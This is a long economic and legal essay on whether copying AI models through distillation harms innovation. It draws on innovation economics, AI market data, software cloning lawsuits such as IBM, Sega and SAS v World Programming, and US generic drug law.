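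Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) treats invention as the production of information. Information is expensive to discover and cheap to pass on, so an inventor who sells it to one customer creates a possible competitor. An inventor who only uses it still reveals part of it, and employees take more with them when they change jobs. Research is also risky, and an inventor who could insure against failure would have less reason to succeed. Arrow concludes that private firms would do too little research, especially basic research, whose results are mainly useful to other researchers.

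The same argument also counts against preventing copying. Once information exists, one more person can use it without leaving less for anyone else, so charging for it excludes people who would have benefited at almost no cost. *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* (Martens, 2025) describes the resulting dilemma for governments, which can either tolerate free-riding to promote competition or clamp down on it and strengthen monopoly profits to encourage investment.

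Foreign copying complicates this further. Trajtenberg, an economist at Tel Aviv University, wrote fifty years later that the logic still held but had assumed a closed economy. When a foreign company copies a model, customers at home may still get a cheaper product, but the copier's profits and skills stay abroad.

The earlier model of lead time also shows how much depends on what the originator can still earn once a copy appears. Suppose, again with invented numbers, now in millions of dollars, that research on a model costs 1,000 and the model sells for 12 months. It earns a margin of 200 a month before a copy appears and 60 a month afterwards. With a lead of $L$ months, profit is

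$$200L + 60(12-L) - 1{,}000 = 140L - 280,$$

so the developer breaks even with a lead of two months. If the margin after copying is only 20, profit is $180L - 760$, and the developer needs about 4.2 months.

| Lead before a copy | Profit if the later margin is 60 | Profit if the later margin is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −280 | −760 |
| 2 months | 0 | −400 |
| 4 months | 280 | −40 |
| 6 months | 560 | 320 |
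| No copy within 12 months | 1,400 | 1,400 |

A developer can therefore protect itself by delaying copies or by keeping customers after a copy arrives.

Risk makes the problem worse because imitators copy only what worked. If half of such projects fail and earn nothing, the developer needs a lead of about 9.1 months to break even on average when the later margin is 60, and about 9.8 months when it is 20.

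### When imitation can increase research

Arrow also argued that a monopolist has less reason to invent than a competitive industry does. Suppose customers buy $100-p$ units at price $p$, and an invention cuts the cost of each unit from 60 to 40. A monopolist's profit would rise from 400 to 900, a gain of 500. In a competitive industry, which sells 40 units at a price of 60, an outside inventor could charge a royalty of 20 per unit and earn 800. The monopolist gains less because part of its new profit replaces the 400 it already earned. Society would gain 1,000 if the product then sold at its new cost, so even the outside inventor has too little incentive.

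This argument applies only to a monopoly that keeps rivals out. Arrow considered a temporary lead that others could overtake to be closer to competition, and today's frontier developers have that kind of lead. The argument would apply to them if protection against copying were strong enough to prevent rivals from catching up.

Bessen and Maskin (2009) argue in *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation* that imitation can even benefit the originator. Their argument requires that each invention build on the last and that firms try different approaches, so that a second firm's research makes the next invention more likely. A copier that understands the current invention may then help produce the next one, which the originator can use.

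In a simplified version of their model, each round of research costs the originator $c$, and somebody makes the next invention with probability $p$. The invention is worth $v$, of which the originator keeps a share $s$. If nobody succeeds, the sequence ends. The whole sequence is then worth

$$W = \frac{s\,p\,v - c}{1-p}$$

to the originator. Suppose that $v$ is 100, $c$ is 20, one firm succeeds half the time, and at least one of two firms succeeds 80% of the time. These numbers are also invented.

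| What the rival does | Originator's share | Value of one invention | Value of the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no rival | 100% | 30 | 60 |
| Copies and does its own research | 50% | 20 | 100 |
| Only copies | 50% | 5 | 10 |

If only one invention is possible, the originator is better off without a rival. Over a whole sequence of inventions, the originator does best with a rival that also does research, as long as the originator keeps at least 40% of the value. A rival that only copies leaves the originator much worse off.

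As evidence, Bessen and Maskin cite American software in the 1980s and 1990s. Courts strengthened patent protection, and the firms that acquired most of the patents then reduced their research spending relative to sales.

AI fits this theory fairly well. Developers build on earlier models, and DeepSeek and richer developers learn from each other's methods. The theory also requires entry to be costly or imitation to take time, because instant, free copying would leave the originator with no revenue. Copying a frontier model still requires a good base model and a lot of computing power.

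The fit is worse if copiers stop publishing what they learn, because an American developer would get little back from a copier whose improvements it couldn't study. Epoch AI saw signs in April 2026 that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

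The theory is also a weaker argument against banning distillation than against patents. In Bessen and Maskin's model, a patent can block the next inventor completely, whereas a developer banned from training on a rival's answers can still do its own research without that shortcut. Their doubts about licensing are more directly relevant. An owner who doesn't know how much a rival expects to earn may ask for too high a fee, which may prevent the next invention. Sequoia's proposed market in training rights could have the same problem.

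Evidence from other industries suggests that competition can be too weak or too strong to encourage innovation. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) studied 311 British companies between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation rose with competition until average margins narrowed to about 5% of sales, after deducting the cost of capital, and fell as competition increased further. The pattern remained when they used privatisations, European trade reforms and monopoly investigations as outside causes of changes in competition, to allow for innovation's own effect on competition.

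Their explanation is that firms at a similar technical level innovate to escape each other, while firms far behind give up if catching up would earn them little. Frontier developers look like the first kind. It is much harder to tell where they are on the curve, because they are spending heavily on future products and their current margins are a poor guide to what they expect to earn. In this account, cheap copying brings more firms close to the leader, which gives the leader more reason to move ahead, but it also shortens the time for which moving ahead is profitable.

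### How innovators protect their returns

Many innovators manage without strong patents, as surveys and studies reviewed by Bessen and Maskin show. In a 1987 survey by Levin and colleagues, managers in electronics and computers said that lead time and getting better at production before rivals did protected their returns more effectively than patents. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner estimated in 1981 that patents raised the cost of imitation in electronics by only 7%, and Levin and colleagues estimated 7 to 15%. In the 1960s, Japanese semiconductor companies took little more than a year to go from an initial discovery to commercial imitation, yet the industry kept innovating. Pharmaceutical companies depend much more on legal exclusivity because rivals can copy a finished drug relatively easily.

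Firms can also rely on secrecy, and are likely to do so more for their most important inventions, because competitors can learn from a patent application (Anton and Yao, 2004). Some firms go further and make their products hard to reverse-engineer. In a model by Henry, an economist at Sciences Po, the protection that earns the innovator the most is generally expensive and doesn't protect well. A defence against distillation can therefore be profitable even if it doesn't stop all copying.

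Lead time protects an AI developer less than it protects a manufacturer whose rivals must first work out how to build a factory, because rivals can train their models on the answers the developer sells. But customers also buy things that a copier doesn't get from those answers. Taboga lists coding tools, search, computing capacity, contractual guarantees and links to a customer's other software. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it lacked the capacity to meet demand. These assets raise what a developer earns after a copy appears, which in the worked example can halve the lead it needs.

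### How fast models lose their customers

Economists have begun to model competition between AI developers, though apparently not distillation itself. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) studies how a developer's prices and openness affect what customers build on its model and how hard it is for them to switch later. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the immediate benefits of publishing a model cover less than half of the immediate costs, so developers must expect to gain later. A free model may therefore be a long-term investment, so its price is weak evidence that it was cheap to make.

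*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on revenue. It tracks weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to most companies' models and easily switch between them. A typical frontier model's share of revenue halved within 12 weeks of its launch period. It had fallen by three quarters after 20 weeks and by 96% after a year. Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share, and the same company's newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on how the share was calculated.

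The price of a given level of capability fell by about 71% a year, almost entirely because new models offered more for the money. Developers seldom changed the price of a model already on sale. A cheap copy therefore hurts the originator mainly by taking its customers.

The open-weight models that copying may have helped to build are only months behind the frontier. According to Zhang and colleagues, the capability gap between the frontier and the best open model shrank from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations between early 2024 and May 2026. At the rate of frontier progress they measured, about 1.03 standard deviations a year, the lag fell from about nine months to four and a half. Epoch AI found a roughly constant lag on its own index, so it is less certain that the lag is shrinking than that it is short.

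By the time an open model catches up, a typical frontier model has lost most of its share to newer models, which limits the damage a late copy can do. If a model's revenue halved every three months, it would earn 80% of its first year's revenue in the first six months. A copy arriving then could affect only the remaining fifth, compared with half if revenue were steady. But revenue falls more slowly than share because the market is growing, and some of the newer rivals may have been trained on the frontier model's answers. The sales data don't show whether a competitor was distilled or built independently.

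Fast obsolescence also leaves little time to recover costs. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, at a 60% margin, a model must reach annual revenue of about 2.6 to 3.1 times its development cost within a month of launch. A model that cost $1 billion to train would need about $3 billion in annual revenue. Developers keep investing partly because much of what they learn carries over to the next model. A developer's lead over its main competitors shrinks by about 40 to 50% a year, much more slowly than a single model loses its share. A rival that copies one model's answers gains little of the methods and infrastructure behind that lead, but it may not need them if it can copy every new model.

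Zhang and colleagues also estimate whether this race attracts too much investment or too little. A developer that improves its model takes some profit from rivals, which benefits the developer but not society. It also gives customers benefits that it can't charge them for. If $s$ is one developer's market share and $s_0$ is the share of the free or open alternative, the ratio of the first effect to the second is

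$$\frac{1-s_0-s}{1-s} = \frac{1-0.19-0.27}{1-0.27} \approx 0.74.$$

A ratio below 1 means that developers invest too little. When the researchers allowed for the open models' progress, $s_0$ rose to 0.39 and the ratio fell to 0.51. As Arrow would have expected, better open models both widened the shortfall in investment and gave customers benefits, worth between 18 and 49% of annual spending on paid models.

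These estimates are rough because they hold rivals' investment plans fixed and the data behind $s_0$ cover a mix of free services and minor models. They also apply to all open models, including those developed without copying. But they suggest that cheap alternatives can both benefit customers and reduce the incentive to invest.

### Cheap models and their users

OpenRouter's traffic has shifted heavily away from the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, as Taboga's estimates show.

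| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Closed models of the four companies, trillion tokens | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four companies' traffic grew nearly fortyfold while their share of total traffic fell sharply. Their share of revenue held up much better because their tokens cost more. Anthropic had the highest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of the 116 weeks that Zhang and colleagues examined, with between a third and two thirds of the total. OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch, so large companies with negotiated contracts have probably moved more slowly.

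Some customers have switched completely. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. One programmer estimated that an hour of AI-assisted coding cost about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. The House Homeland Security Committee investigated why American companies adopt Chinese models, and obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor. It found that the models are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems.

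The adoption figures show that cheap models are winning customers, but not that copying is what made those models cheap.

### How investors reacted

Share prices are another way to judge who loses from imitation. Taboga compared how they moved in the days around the releases of DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
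| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| OpenAI (pre-listing futures) | – | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (pre-listing futures) | – | −1.8% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | – | −35.1% |

R1 came with claims of very low training costs, and investors seem to have concluded that developers would need fewer chips. Nvidia lost $589 billion in value on 27 January, and its shares recovered by about 9% the next day, as Mok noted in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. That conclusion proved wrong, at least over the following year, as Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later.

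K3 was closer in price to American models, and the companies that lost the most were two other Chinese developers that sold similar models and had no other large business. If investors had seen K3 mainly as proof that American research was easy to copy, Anthropic and OpenAI should have lost the most. But futures on those two companies trade thinly on cryptocurrency exchanges, so their prices are unreliable. Both periods overlapped with company earnings reports, and the second also overlapped with a wider fall in semiconductor shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The table therefore can't isolate the effect of either model, let alone of copying.

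### Why continued investment doesn't prove that copying is harmless

American developers have kept growing while their models were being copied. Zhang and colleagues estimate that total revenue has grown about threefold a year at OpenAI and about four and a half times a year at Anthropic. The four largest American cloud companies planned about $325 billion of capital spending for 2025, and forecasts for 2026 exceeded $500 billion. Investment has not collapsed, but these figures don't show how much companies would have invested without copying.

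Copying can stop some projects while others carry on. In the worked example with a later margin of 60, the developer earns 1,560 before research costs if its lead is six months, and 1,140 if its lead is three. A project that costs 1,000 is profitable either way, but one that costs 1,200 is profitable only with the longer lead, so it never starts if the lead is three months. Even then, an outsider would see a developer that was still investing and profitable.

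Rapid growth in demand can also hide the revenue lost to copying. If the market doubles while copying takes a third of each developer's revenue, revenue still rises by a third. Much of the capital spending pays for serving customers, so it could continue even if research slowed. Investors may also be spending now because they expect better protection against copying later, or because they hope to have backed one of the few developers left.

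Copying may also lead developers to put more money into products and less into discoveries that rivals can learn from. Epoch AI points out that developers could also keep their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers. Spending might then stay as high as before, but everyone else would lose access to the best models.

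## Imitation disputes in the software industry

Software companies have fought over imitation since the early 1980s, long enough to see what happened to the firms that were copied. Copyright protects a program's code but not its function, so a rival may write a different program that does the same job. The disputes have mostly been about how the rival learned what the original program does, and what it took in the process.

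### The IBM clones

IBM built its 1981 personal computer largely from parts that anyone could buy. The main exception was the BIOS, a small program on a chip that other software used to control the hardware. A competing computer could run IBM software reliably only if its BIOS behaved the same way. IBM printed the complete BIOS code in a technical manual, so rivals could read it, but IBM owned the copyright. Some companies, including Eagle and Cordata, copied the code anyway and IBM sued them, according to Advent of Computing (2019), a podcast on computing history.

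Compaq and Phoenix Technologies avoided this with a method called a clean room:

1. An engineer reads IBM's code and works out what each part does.
2. That engineer writes a specification, which describes what each function must do but contains none of IBM's code.
3. A second engineer, who has never seen the code, receives only the specification and writes a new program that meets it.

Compaq's lawyers warned that anyone who had even glanced at IBM's code could taint the project. Phoenix chose a second engineer who was used to Texas Instruments processors rather than the Intel ones in IBM's machine, and it recorded everything that passed between the two sides. It could then argue that nothing in its program came from IBM's code, "no matter how closely the two matched", in the words of History of Information's *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible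 ROM Bios*.

Compaq kept its BIOS for its own computers, but Phoenix sold its version to anyone who wanted to build a clone. Few earlier substitutes had matched IBM's, and Kaypro Journal's *PC BIOS* reports that the clone market stayed small until Phoenix started selling in 1984. It also quotes David Bradley, an engineer on the original PC, as saying that IBM thought of the BIOS as protection only after the fact and that rivals easily worked around it.

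IBM tried to regain control of the PC market in 1987 with the PS/2, whose new internal design was incompatible with customers' existing equipment. Compaq and eight other companies developed a compatible alternative and offered it free to the industry, according to The World's *Silicon cowboys* (2016). IBM never recovered its position and sold its PC business to Lenovo in 2005. Buyers got cheaper computers from many competing manufacturers. Microsoft and Intel, which supplied the clone makers as well as IBM, gained more from the PC in the long run than IBM did.

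### Consoles and copying along the way

Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console without a licence. To learn what the console required, it disassembled the code on three Sega game cartridges, turning it from machine code into something a programmer could read. This involved copying Sega's code, although Accolade then wrote its own games. In April 1992 a judge ruled for Sega. According to Belgard in the newsletter Microprocessor Report, the decision effectively outlawed disassembly.

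An appeals court reversed that ruling within five months. It held in *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade, Inc.* (Reinhardt, 1992) that disassembly is fair use when someone has a legitimate reason to study a program's unprotected functions and no other way to access them. The companies settled in 1993, and Accolade became a Sega licensee. Sega stopped making consoles in 2001 after losing to other console makers such as Sony, not to Accolade.

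Connectix went further than Accolade and imitated the console itself. Its Virtual Game Station let people play Sony PlayStation games on an ordinary computer. Connectix repeatedly copied Sony's BIOS during development, but its finished product contained none of Sony's copyrighted material, according to the opinion reproduced by Digital Law Online. The same appeals court accepted the copying as fair use in 2000. Mondaq's *Copyright Law* notes that the ruling extended the Sega decision to copying that was not technically necessary. Sony bought the Virtual Game Station in 2001 and discontinued it.

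Atari did worse because its lawyers got a copy of Nintendo's code from the US Copyright Office by falsely claiming to need it for a lawsuit. In September 1992, a different appeals court ruled that Atari's reverse engineering would have been fair use if it had not relied on the illicit copy (Tener, 1993, *COMPARISON OF ATARI AND SEGA AS TO COPYRIGHT INFRINGEMENT BY REVERSE ENGINEERING*).

### Menus and Java

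In *Lotus v. Borland*, Borland had copied the visible menus of the market-leading spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3, but none of its code. Borland's spreadsheet had the same 469 menu commands in the same arrangement. Lotus customers had written macros, short programs built from those commands, and without the copied menus they would have had to rewrite their macros to switch.

An appeals court ruled for Borland in 1995. It compared the menus to the buttons on a video recorder and called them a "method of operation", which copyright does not protect. The Supreme Court split four to four the next year, so the ruling stood but set no national precedent. By then Microsoft's Excel had overtaken both products, IBM had bought Lotus, and Borland had sold its spreadsheet.

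Google copied about 11,500 lines of Oracle's Java code for its Android phone system so that programmers who knew Java could quickly start writing for Android. These lines name Java's functions and specify how to call them. Google mostly wrote its own code to carry the functions out. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled six to two that the copying was fair use. The *Intellectual Property Update* (2023) from the American law firm Eckert Seamans aptly says that the Court "excused" the copying, because the Court did not decide whether Oracle could own such an interface.

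AI companies copy interfaces too. Many of them, including DeepSeek, accept requests in the format that OpenAI designed for its API, so a customer can try a different model by changing a few settings. This practice has caused little controversy. The Lotus and Google decisions apply quite directly to it, but are less relevant to training on another model's answers.

### SAS Institute and World Programming

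SAS Institute sells statistical software and had revenue of $2.3 billion in 2009. Its customers had written thousands of programs in the SAS language, which only SAS's software could run, so a customer who switched to other software had to rewrite its programs. World Programming (WPL), a small British company founded in 2002, set out to build a substitute that would run the same programs and give the same results.

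WPL never saw SAS's source code. Its programmers read the manuals and bought 12 copies of the Learning Edition, a version for students. These cost up to about $200 each, while a full licence for one PC cost £3,200 a year. To install the Learning Edition, users had to accept terms that forbade reverse engineering and allowed use only for "non-production purposes". WPL's programmers ran the same programs through both products and changed WPL's product until the outputs matched. They had little choice but to match SAS exactly, because their customers treated any difference as a bug.

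World Programming Ltd (WPL) still needed skill to match the outputs of SAS's software. The first English judgment in the dispute, *SAS Institute Inc v World Programming Ltd* (Arnold 2010), examines how both products calculate percentiles. Statisticians have proposed many definitions of a percentile, and SAS offered five. WPL's programmers had to understand the statistics, and they wrote at least 5,000 lines of code to support the procedure that included those calculations.

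WPL also did something that closely resembles distillation. It used SAS's software to print out which American state each zip code belonged to, then put the data into its own product. Where SAS's answer differed from the official records, WPL made its product give SAS's answer. Arnold's provisional view was that none of WPL's uses of the Learning Edition infringed copyright, "except perhaps" this one.

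In *SAS Institute v WPL* (2012), the EU's highest court held that copyright in a program does not cover its functions, programming language or file formats, because protecting functions would let owners "monopolise ideas, to the detriment of technological progress". A licensed customer may also observe, study and test a program to learn the ideas behind it, and a contract can't take that right away.

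*Reverse engineering and copyright in programming languages and data file formats* (Davey, 2013) reports that Arnold then held that WPL could do this even though its purpose went beyond its licence. He dismissed SAS's claims, except over some limited copying of its manuals. SAS appealed and lost. In *SAS Institute Inc v World Programming Ltd*, Lewison (2013) agreed with the result but complained that the EU court's language was "disappointingly compressed, if not obscure".

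American courts treated the contract differently. A judge in North Carolina ruled before trial that WPL had broken the licence. A jury then found that WPL had obtained the licence by fraud and engaged in unfair trade practices. It set damages at $26.4 million, which state law tripled to $79.1 million. On appeal, WPL argued that "reverse engineering" meant recovering a program's code. The appeals court consulted dictionaries and rejected this definition, holding that WPL broke the ban on reverse engineering by analysing how SAS's product worked in order to recreate it (Wilkinson, 2017, *SAS Institute, Inc. v. World Programming Limited*).

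Wilkinson nevertheless refused to order WPL to stop selling its product. SAS's expert had estimated its lost profits up to the trial at $13.5 million, so the jury's award already covered a good deal of future loss. An order would probably also have ruined WPL and forced its American customers to replace their software.

SAS then had trouble collecting the money. An English court refused to enforce the award, and in 2020 the American appeals court upheld two injunctions protecting it. AIPLA's *SAS $79 Million Win Shielded From UK Ruling by Fourth Circuit* (2020) describes them as a defense against "collateral attacks" in Britain. One of the injunctions barred WPL from taking on new American customers until it had paid. A Chinese AI developer with few American customers would have less to lose from such an order.

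Wilkinson had left the copyright question open, and SAS sued again in Texas. It claimed that WPL had copied SAS's input formats and output designs, but not its code. In *SAS Institute, Inc. v. World Programming Limited* (2023), the Federal Circuit upheld the dismissal. WPL had shown that an early version of SAS was in the public domain and that much of what it had copied was not protectable, and SAS never identified which remaining parts were its own protected expression. Because SAS lost for lack of proof, another company might still win a claim over the design of its outputs. One judge dissented, calling the decision a "far-reaching change", and Crouch (2023), in *Federal Circuit Narrows Scope for Copyrighting Software Function*, calls it controversial.

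WPL's substitute did SAS little visible damage. Several customers switched, but SAS's lost profits on American sales by the time of the 2015 trial equalled only about 0.6% of its 2009 revenue. In 2017 Wilkinson still described SAS as the world's largest privately held software company. WPL also survived, and the American software company Altair bought it in 2021.

### How distillation differs from cloning

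Like WPL, a distiller learns from what a product does without seeing its inner workings. The table compares distillers with two of the companies that imitated software.

| | Phoenix | WPL | A distiller |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it studied | IBM's published code | Manuals and outputs | The teacher model's answers |
| What it made from them | A specification, then new code | New code | Training data |
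| Original material in the new product | None | Very little, such as the zip code data | No stored answers as a rule, but weights fitted to them |
| Accepted terms forbidding this | No | Yes | Usually |

At Phoenix and WPL, programmers had to understand what they were imitating well enough to write it again. Engineers doing distillation need to know how to choose questions, filter answers and train a model, which is difficult, but they don't need to know how to solve the physics problems whose solutions they collect. WPL's zip code data is the exception, because there WPL used the answers themselves, and this was the use that troubled Arnold.

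A clean room has no obvious counterpart in distillation, because it keeps the original material away from whoever builds the new product, whereas a distiller trains its model on the original model's answers. In the nearest equivalent, one team would use Claude to find out which tasks it does well, then write similar tasks with automatic tests. A second team would train a model on those tasks by reinforcement learning, without seeing any of Claude's answers. This would lose most of the savings that make distillation attractive. The second team's base model might also have already been trained on Claude's answers from the web, much as a clean-room engineer might already have seen IBM's manual.

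Even a perfect clean room would protect the developer only against a copyright claim. Using Claude this way would still break Anthropic's ban on building competing products. WPL had no access to SAS's code but still owed $79 million because it had accepted a licence.

Customers also had more to gain from cloning than they do from distillation. Businesses had bought software for the IBM PC, Lotus users had written macros, and SAS customers had libraries of programs, so they could switch only to a rival that closely matched the original. A business can replace Claude with another model even if that model was not trained on Claude's answers. Distillation may give the business a cheaper or better model, but it is seldom needed to move existing work to another provider.

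### What each side can use

People who defend distillation can point out that courts have repeatedly refused to let software companies own what their programs do, even when a rival studied the product closely in order to replace it. The IBM clones also show that an imitated firm can lose its market while customers and the rest of the industry benefit greatly. AI developers have themselves relied on the Sega and Connectix decisions to defend training on copyrighted books. If copying a book to learn from it is acceptable because the finished model doesn't contain the book, a distiller can make much the same argument about the answers it collected.

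The European ruling protects someone who has the right to use a copy of a program and studies it while running it. It may not protect developers who train on the outputs of a competitor's model. An API customer never receives a copy of the model, and it is doubtful whether collecting a million answers to train on counts as studying the "ideas and principles" behind a program.

Opponents of distillation can cite the American judgment against WPL to answer the objection that a distiller has already paid the AI developer's normal price for every answer. WPL had also paid the normal price, roughly $2,000 in all, and the jury still awarded SAS more than ten thousand times as much before the award was tripled. Wilkinson reasoned that anyone harmed by a breach of the kind of clause WPL violated would probably lose profits. SAS had to address how long WPL would have needed to build its product without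 the Learning Edition, and a computer scientist testified about this. An AI developer would need a similar estimate for a rival's model, and the disagreement over how much Claude contributed to Kimi K3 suggests that this would be hard to produce.

The Atari ruling supports those who want to punish deceit and leave honest imitation alone. WPL's case makes the two harder to distinguish, because the jury found fraud although the judgments mention no false names or stolen accounts. A company that accepts a developer's terms while planning to break them may be committing fraud even if it opens the account in its own name.

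Opponents of distillation can also argue that judges could leave software functions free to imitate partly because imitation was slow. Compaq announced its first compatible computer about 15 months after the IBM PC, and Phoenix's BIOS came almost three years after it. WPL had been working for nearly eight years when Arnold found that its product still lacked many of SAS's functions. By one estimate, the best open-weight AI models are only about four and a half months behind the frontier. The models they compete with also cost far more to develop than the IBM PC, which IBM put together in about a year.

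## Imitation disputes in the pharmaceutical industry

A new drug is much closer to a frontier model in cost than the IBM PC was. *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals* (Hemphill and Sampat, 2025) cites estimates of more than $1.5 billion for each approved drug, including the cost of the many that fail. Companies spend this money finding a molecule and proving in trials that it works. Another manufacturer can then make the same pill cheaply.

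American law once made it hard to copy a drug even after its patent had expired. Since 1962 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required proof that a drug is effective as well as safe. A company that wanted to sell a generic copy of another firm's drug usually had to run its own trials, because the law treated the originator's unpublished results as trade secrets. Repeating the trials wasted money and could mean withholding from some patients a treatment that doctors already knew to be effective. More than 100 drugs reportedly had no generic competitor although their patents had expired.

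Originators complained too, because they applied for a patent when they discovered a drug, and trials and official review then used up years of the patent before they could sell it.

### Roche v. Bolar

Roche's patent on the active ingredient in its sleeping pill Dalmane expired on 17 January 1984. Bolar, a generic manufacturer, expected approval of its own version to take more than two years. In mid-1983 it bought five kilograms of the ingredient from a foreign supplier so that it could finish its tests early and start selling soon after the patent expired, and Roche sued.

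In *Roche Products Inc. v. Bolar Pharmaceutical Co* (1984), Bolar argued that patent law allows experiments. The Federal Circuit ruled for Roche, holding that the exception covers experiments done out of curiosity or for amusement, not tests with a commercial purpose. Generic makers would therefore have to wait for a patent to expire before they could begin testing, which gave originators perhaps two extra years without competition. Roche also wanted Bolar's test data confiscated and destroyed. The judges left that decision to the lower court and the policy question to Congress, which was already considering bills on both sides' complaints.

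### The settlement of 1984

Congress addressed both complaints in the Hatch-Waxman Act later that year. Generic makers may now test a drug before its patent expires. Instead of repeating the originator's trials, they now need only show bioequivalence, meaning the body absorbs the same active ingredient at the same rate and to the same extent.

In return, originators received data exclusivity, a fixed period in which rivals may not rely on the originators' trials but may still run their own. *Raising the Barriers to Access to Medicines in the Developing World* gives most of the American periods below. Congress later added the period for biological drugs, which are made from living sources.

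| What the company has done | Period of exclusivity |
|---|---|
| Brought out a drug with a new active ingredient | 5 years |
| Run new trials to support a change to an existing drug | 3 years |
| Developed a drug for a rare disease | 7 years |
| Tested a drug in children | 6 months more |
| Brought out a new biological drug | 12 years |

Other countries often grant longer protection. *Ideation and implementation of an open science drug discovery business model* lists ten years in the European Union and eight in Canada for a new active ingredient.

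The Act also gives originators back part of the patent time they lost. If testing takes $T$ years after the patent is issued, official review takes $R$ years, and $P$ years of the patent remain at approval, the extension is normally

$$E = \min\left(\frac{T}{2}+R,\; 5,\; 14-P\right).$$

Suppose a 17-year patent is issued on the day testing starts. After six years of testing and one of review, ten years remain, and a four-year extension gives the originator 14 years of protection on the market. After ten years of testing and one of review, six years remain, and the extension is capped at five, which gives 11 years. The four extra years of testing therefore shorten the originator's protection by three years. Hemphill and Sampat cite research showing that companies neglect cancer drugs that need long trials, as one would expect under such a rule.

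Congress expected some patents to be invalid, and it gave generic makers a reason to attack them:

1. The originator lists its patents in an FDA register called the Orange Book. The FDA does not check whether they are relevant.
2. A generic maker applies for approval and explains why the listed patents are invalid or don't cover its product. For a new active ingredient, it can do this from the fourth year.
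3. If the originator sues promptly, the FDA has to withhold approval for up to 30 months while the court considers the case.
4. The first generic maker to file such a challenge may get 180 days before other generics can enter.

The reward is necessary because one company's victory would otherwise open the market to every competitor, including those that paid nothing for the lawsuit. China has since adopted a similar reward, which lasts 12 months, according to *Characteristics and outcomes of the drug patent linkage system in China*.

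### Effects on prices and originators

Copying became much faster and more common. Cook's 1998 study for the Congressional Budget Office, *How Increased Competition from Generic Drugs Has Affected Prices and Returns*, found that for top-selling drugs the average gap between patent expiry and the first generic fell from more than three years to less than three months. In 1983, only 35% of top-selling drugs with expired patents (excluding antibiotics and the oldest drugs) had a generic version, but by 1998 nearly all did. Generics' share of prescription drugs sold, measured in units such as pills, rose from 19% in 1984 to 43% in 1996. By 2022, generics filled an estimated 91% of prescriptions, according to *Analysis of New Generic Markets* (ASPE, 2025), a brief from the US health department.

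How far a drug's price falls depends on how many companies make a generic version. *Generic Competition and Drug Prices* (Conrad and Lutter, 2019) compared manufacturers' prices for drugs that first faced a generic between 2015 and 2017.

| Generic producers | Median generic price, as a share of the earlier brand price |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61% |
| 2 | 47% |
| 4 | 21% |
| 6 | 6% |
| 10 or more | 1% |

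In Medicare data, ASPE found smaller price reductions, about 20% with three competitors and 70 to 80% with ten or more. The two studies used different prices and methods, but both found that a single generic copy lowers prices much less than several do.

Cook estimated that generic competition had cut originators' average return from marketing a new drug by about 12%, or $27 million in 1990 dollars, even after allowing for the patent extensions. The Act caused only part of this decline, since states had also let pharmacists substitute generics and health insurers had encouraged substitution.

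Companies that develop new drugs still sell them for many years before facing a generic competitor. Grabowski, Long and colleagues (2021) found in *Continuing trends in U.S. brand-name and generic drug competition* that drugs first facing a generic in 2017 to 2019 had been on the market for an average of 14.1 years. A year after generics arrived, the brand kept only 23% of unit sales. Biological drugs may have longer exclusivity, with a median of 21.5 years against 14.4 for conventional drugs in *Market Exclusivity Length for Drugs with New Generic or Biosimilar Competition, 2012-2018* (2020), but that sample included only four biological drugs.

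These figures don't settle whether the bargain was good. Hemphill and Sampat think the right amount of exclusivity was unknown in 1984 and is still unclear.

### How both sides abused the rules

Originators learned to patent coatings, doses and methods of use as well as the active ingredient. In Hemphill and Sampat's data, the median new drug approved in the mid-1980s had one listed patent, and by 2012 to 2014 it had seven. Between the mid-1980s and the early 2000s, the average time from approval to the last patent's expiry rose from about 15 years to 18. Drug makers say these patents protect useful inventions (Hickey and Ward, 2024, *The Role of Patents and Regulatory Exclusivities in Drug Pricing*). But in challenges litigated to the end, originators won 92% of cases over the main patent and only 32% of cases over the minor ones.

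An originator can also pay a challenger to give up. Suppose a drug sells for $1 billion a year, and generics would take 80% of sales at a 40% discount. Each year of delay then costs buyers, and earns the originator, roughly

$$\$1{,}000\text{ million} \times 0.8 \times 0.4 = \$320\text{ million}.$$

The originator could give a challenger $150 million of that and still come out ahead, and the challenger might earn less by competing. The 180-day reward makes the payment more effective, because paying off the first challenger can delay the others. PharmTech's *FTC Finds 60% Increase in Pay-to-Delay Deals* reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, found that settlements with a payment delayed generics 17 months longer than those without. The FTC (2010) estimated that these deals cost consumers $3.5 billion a year.

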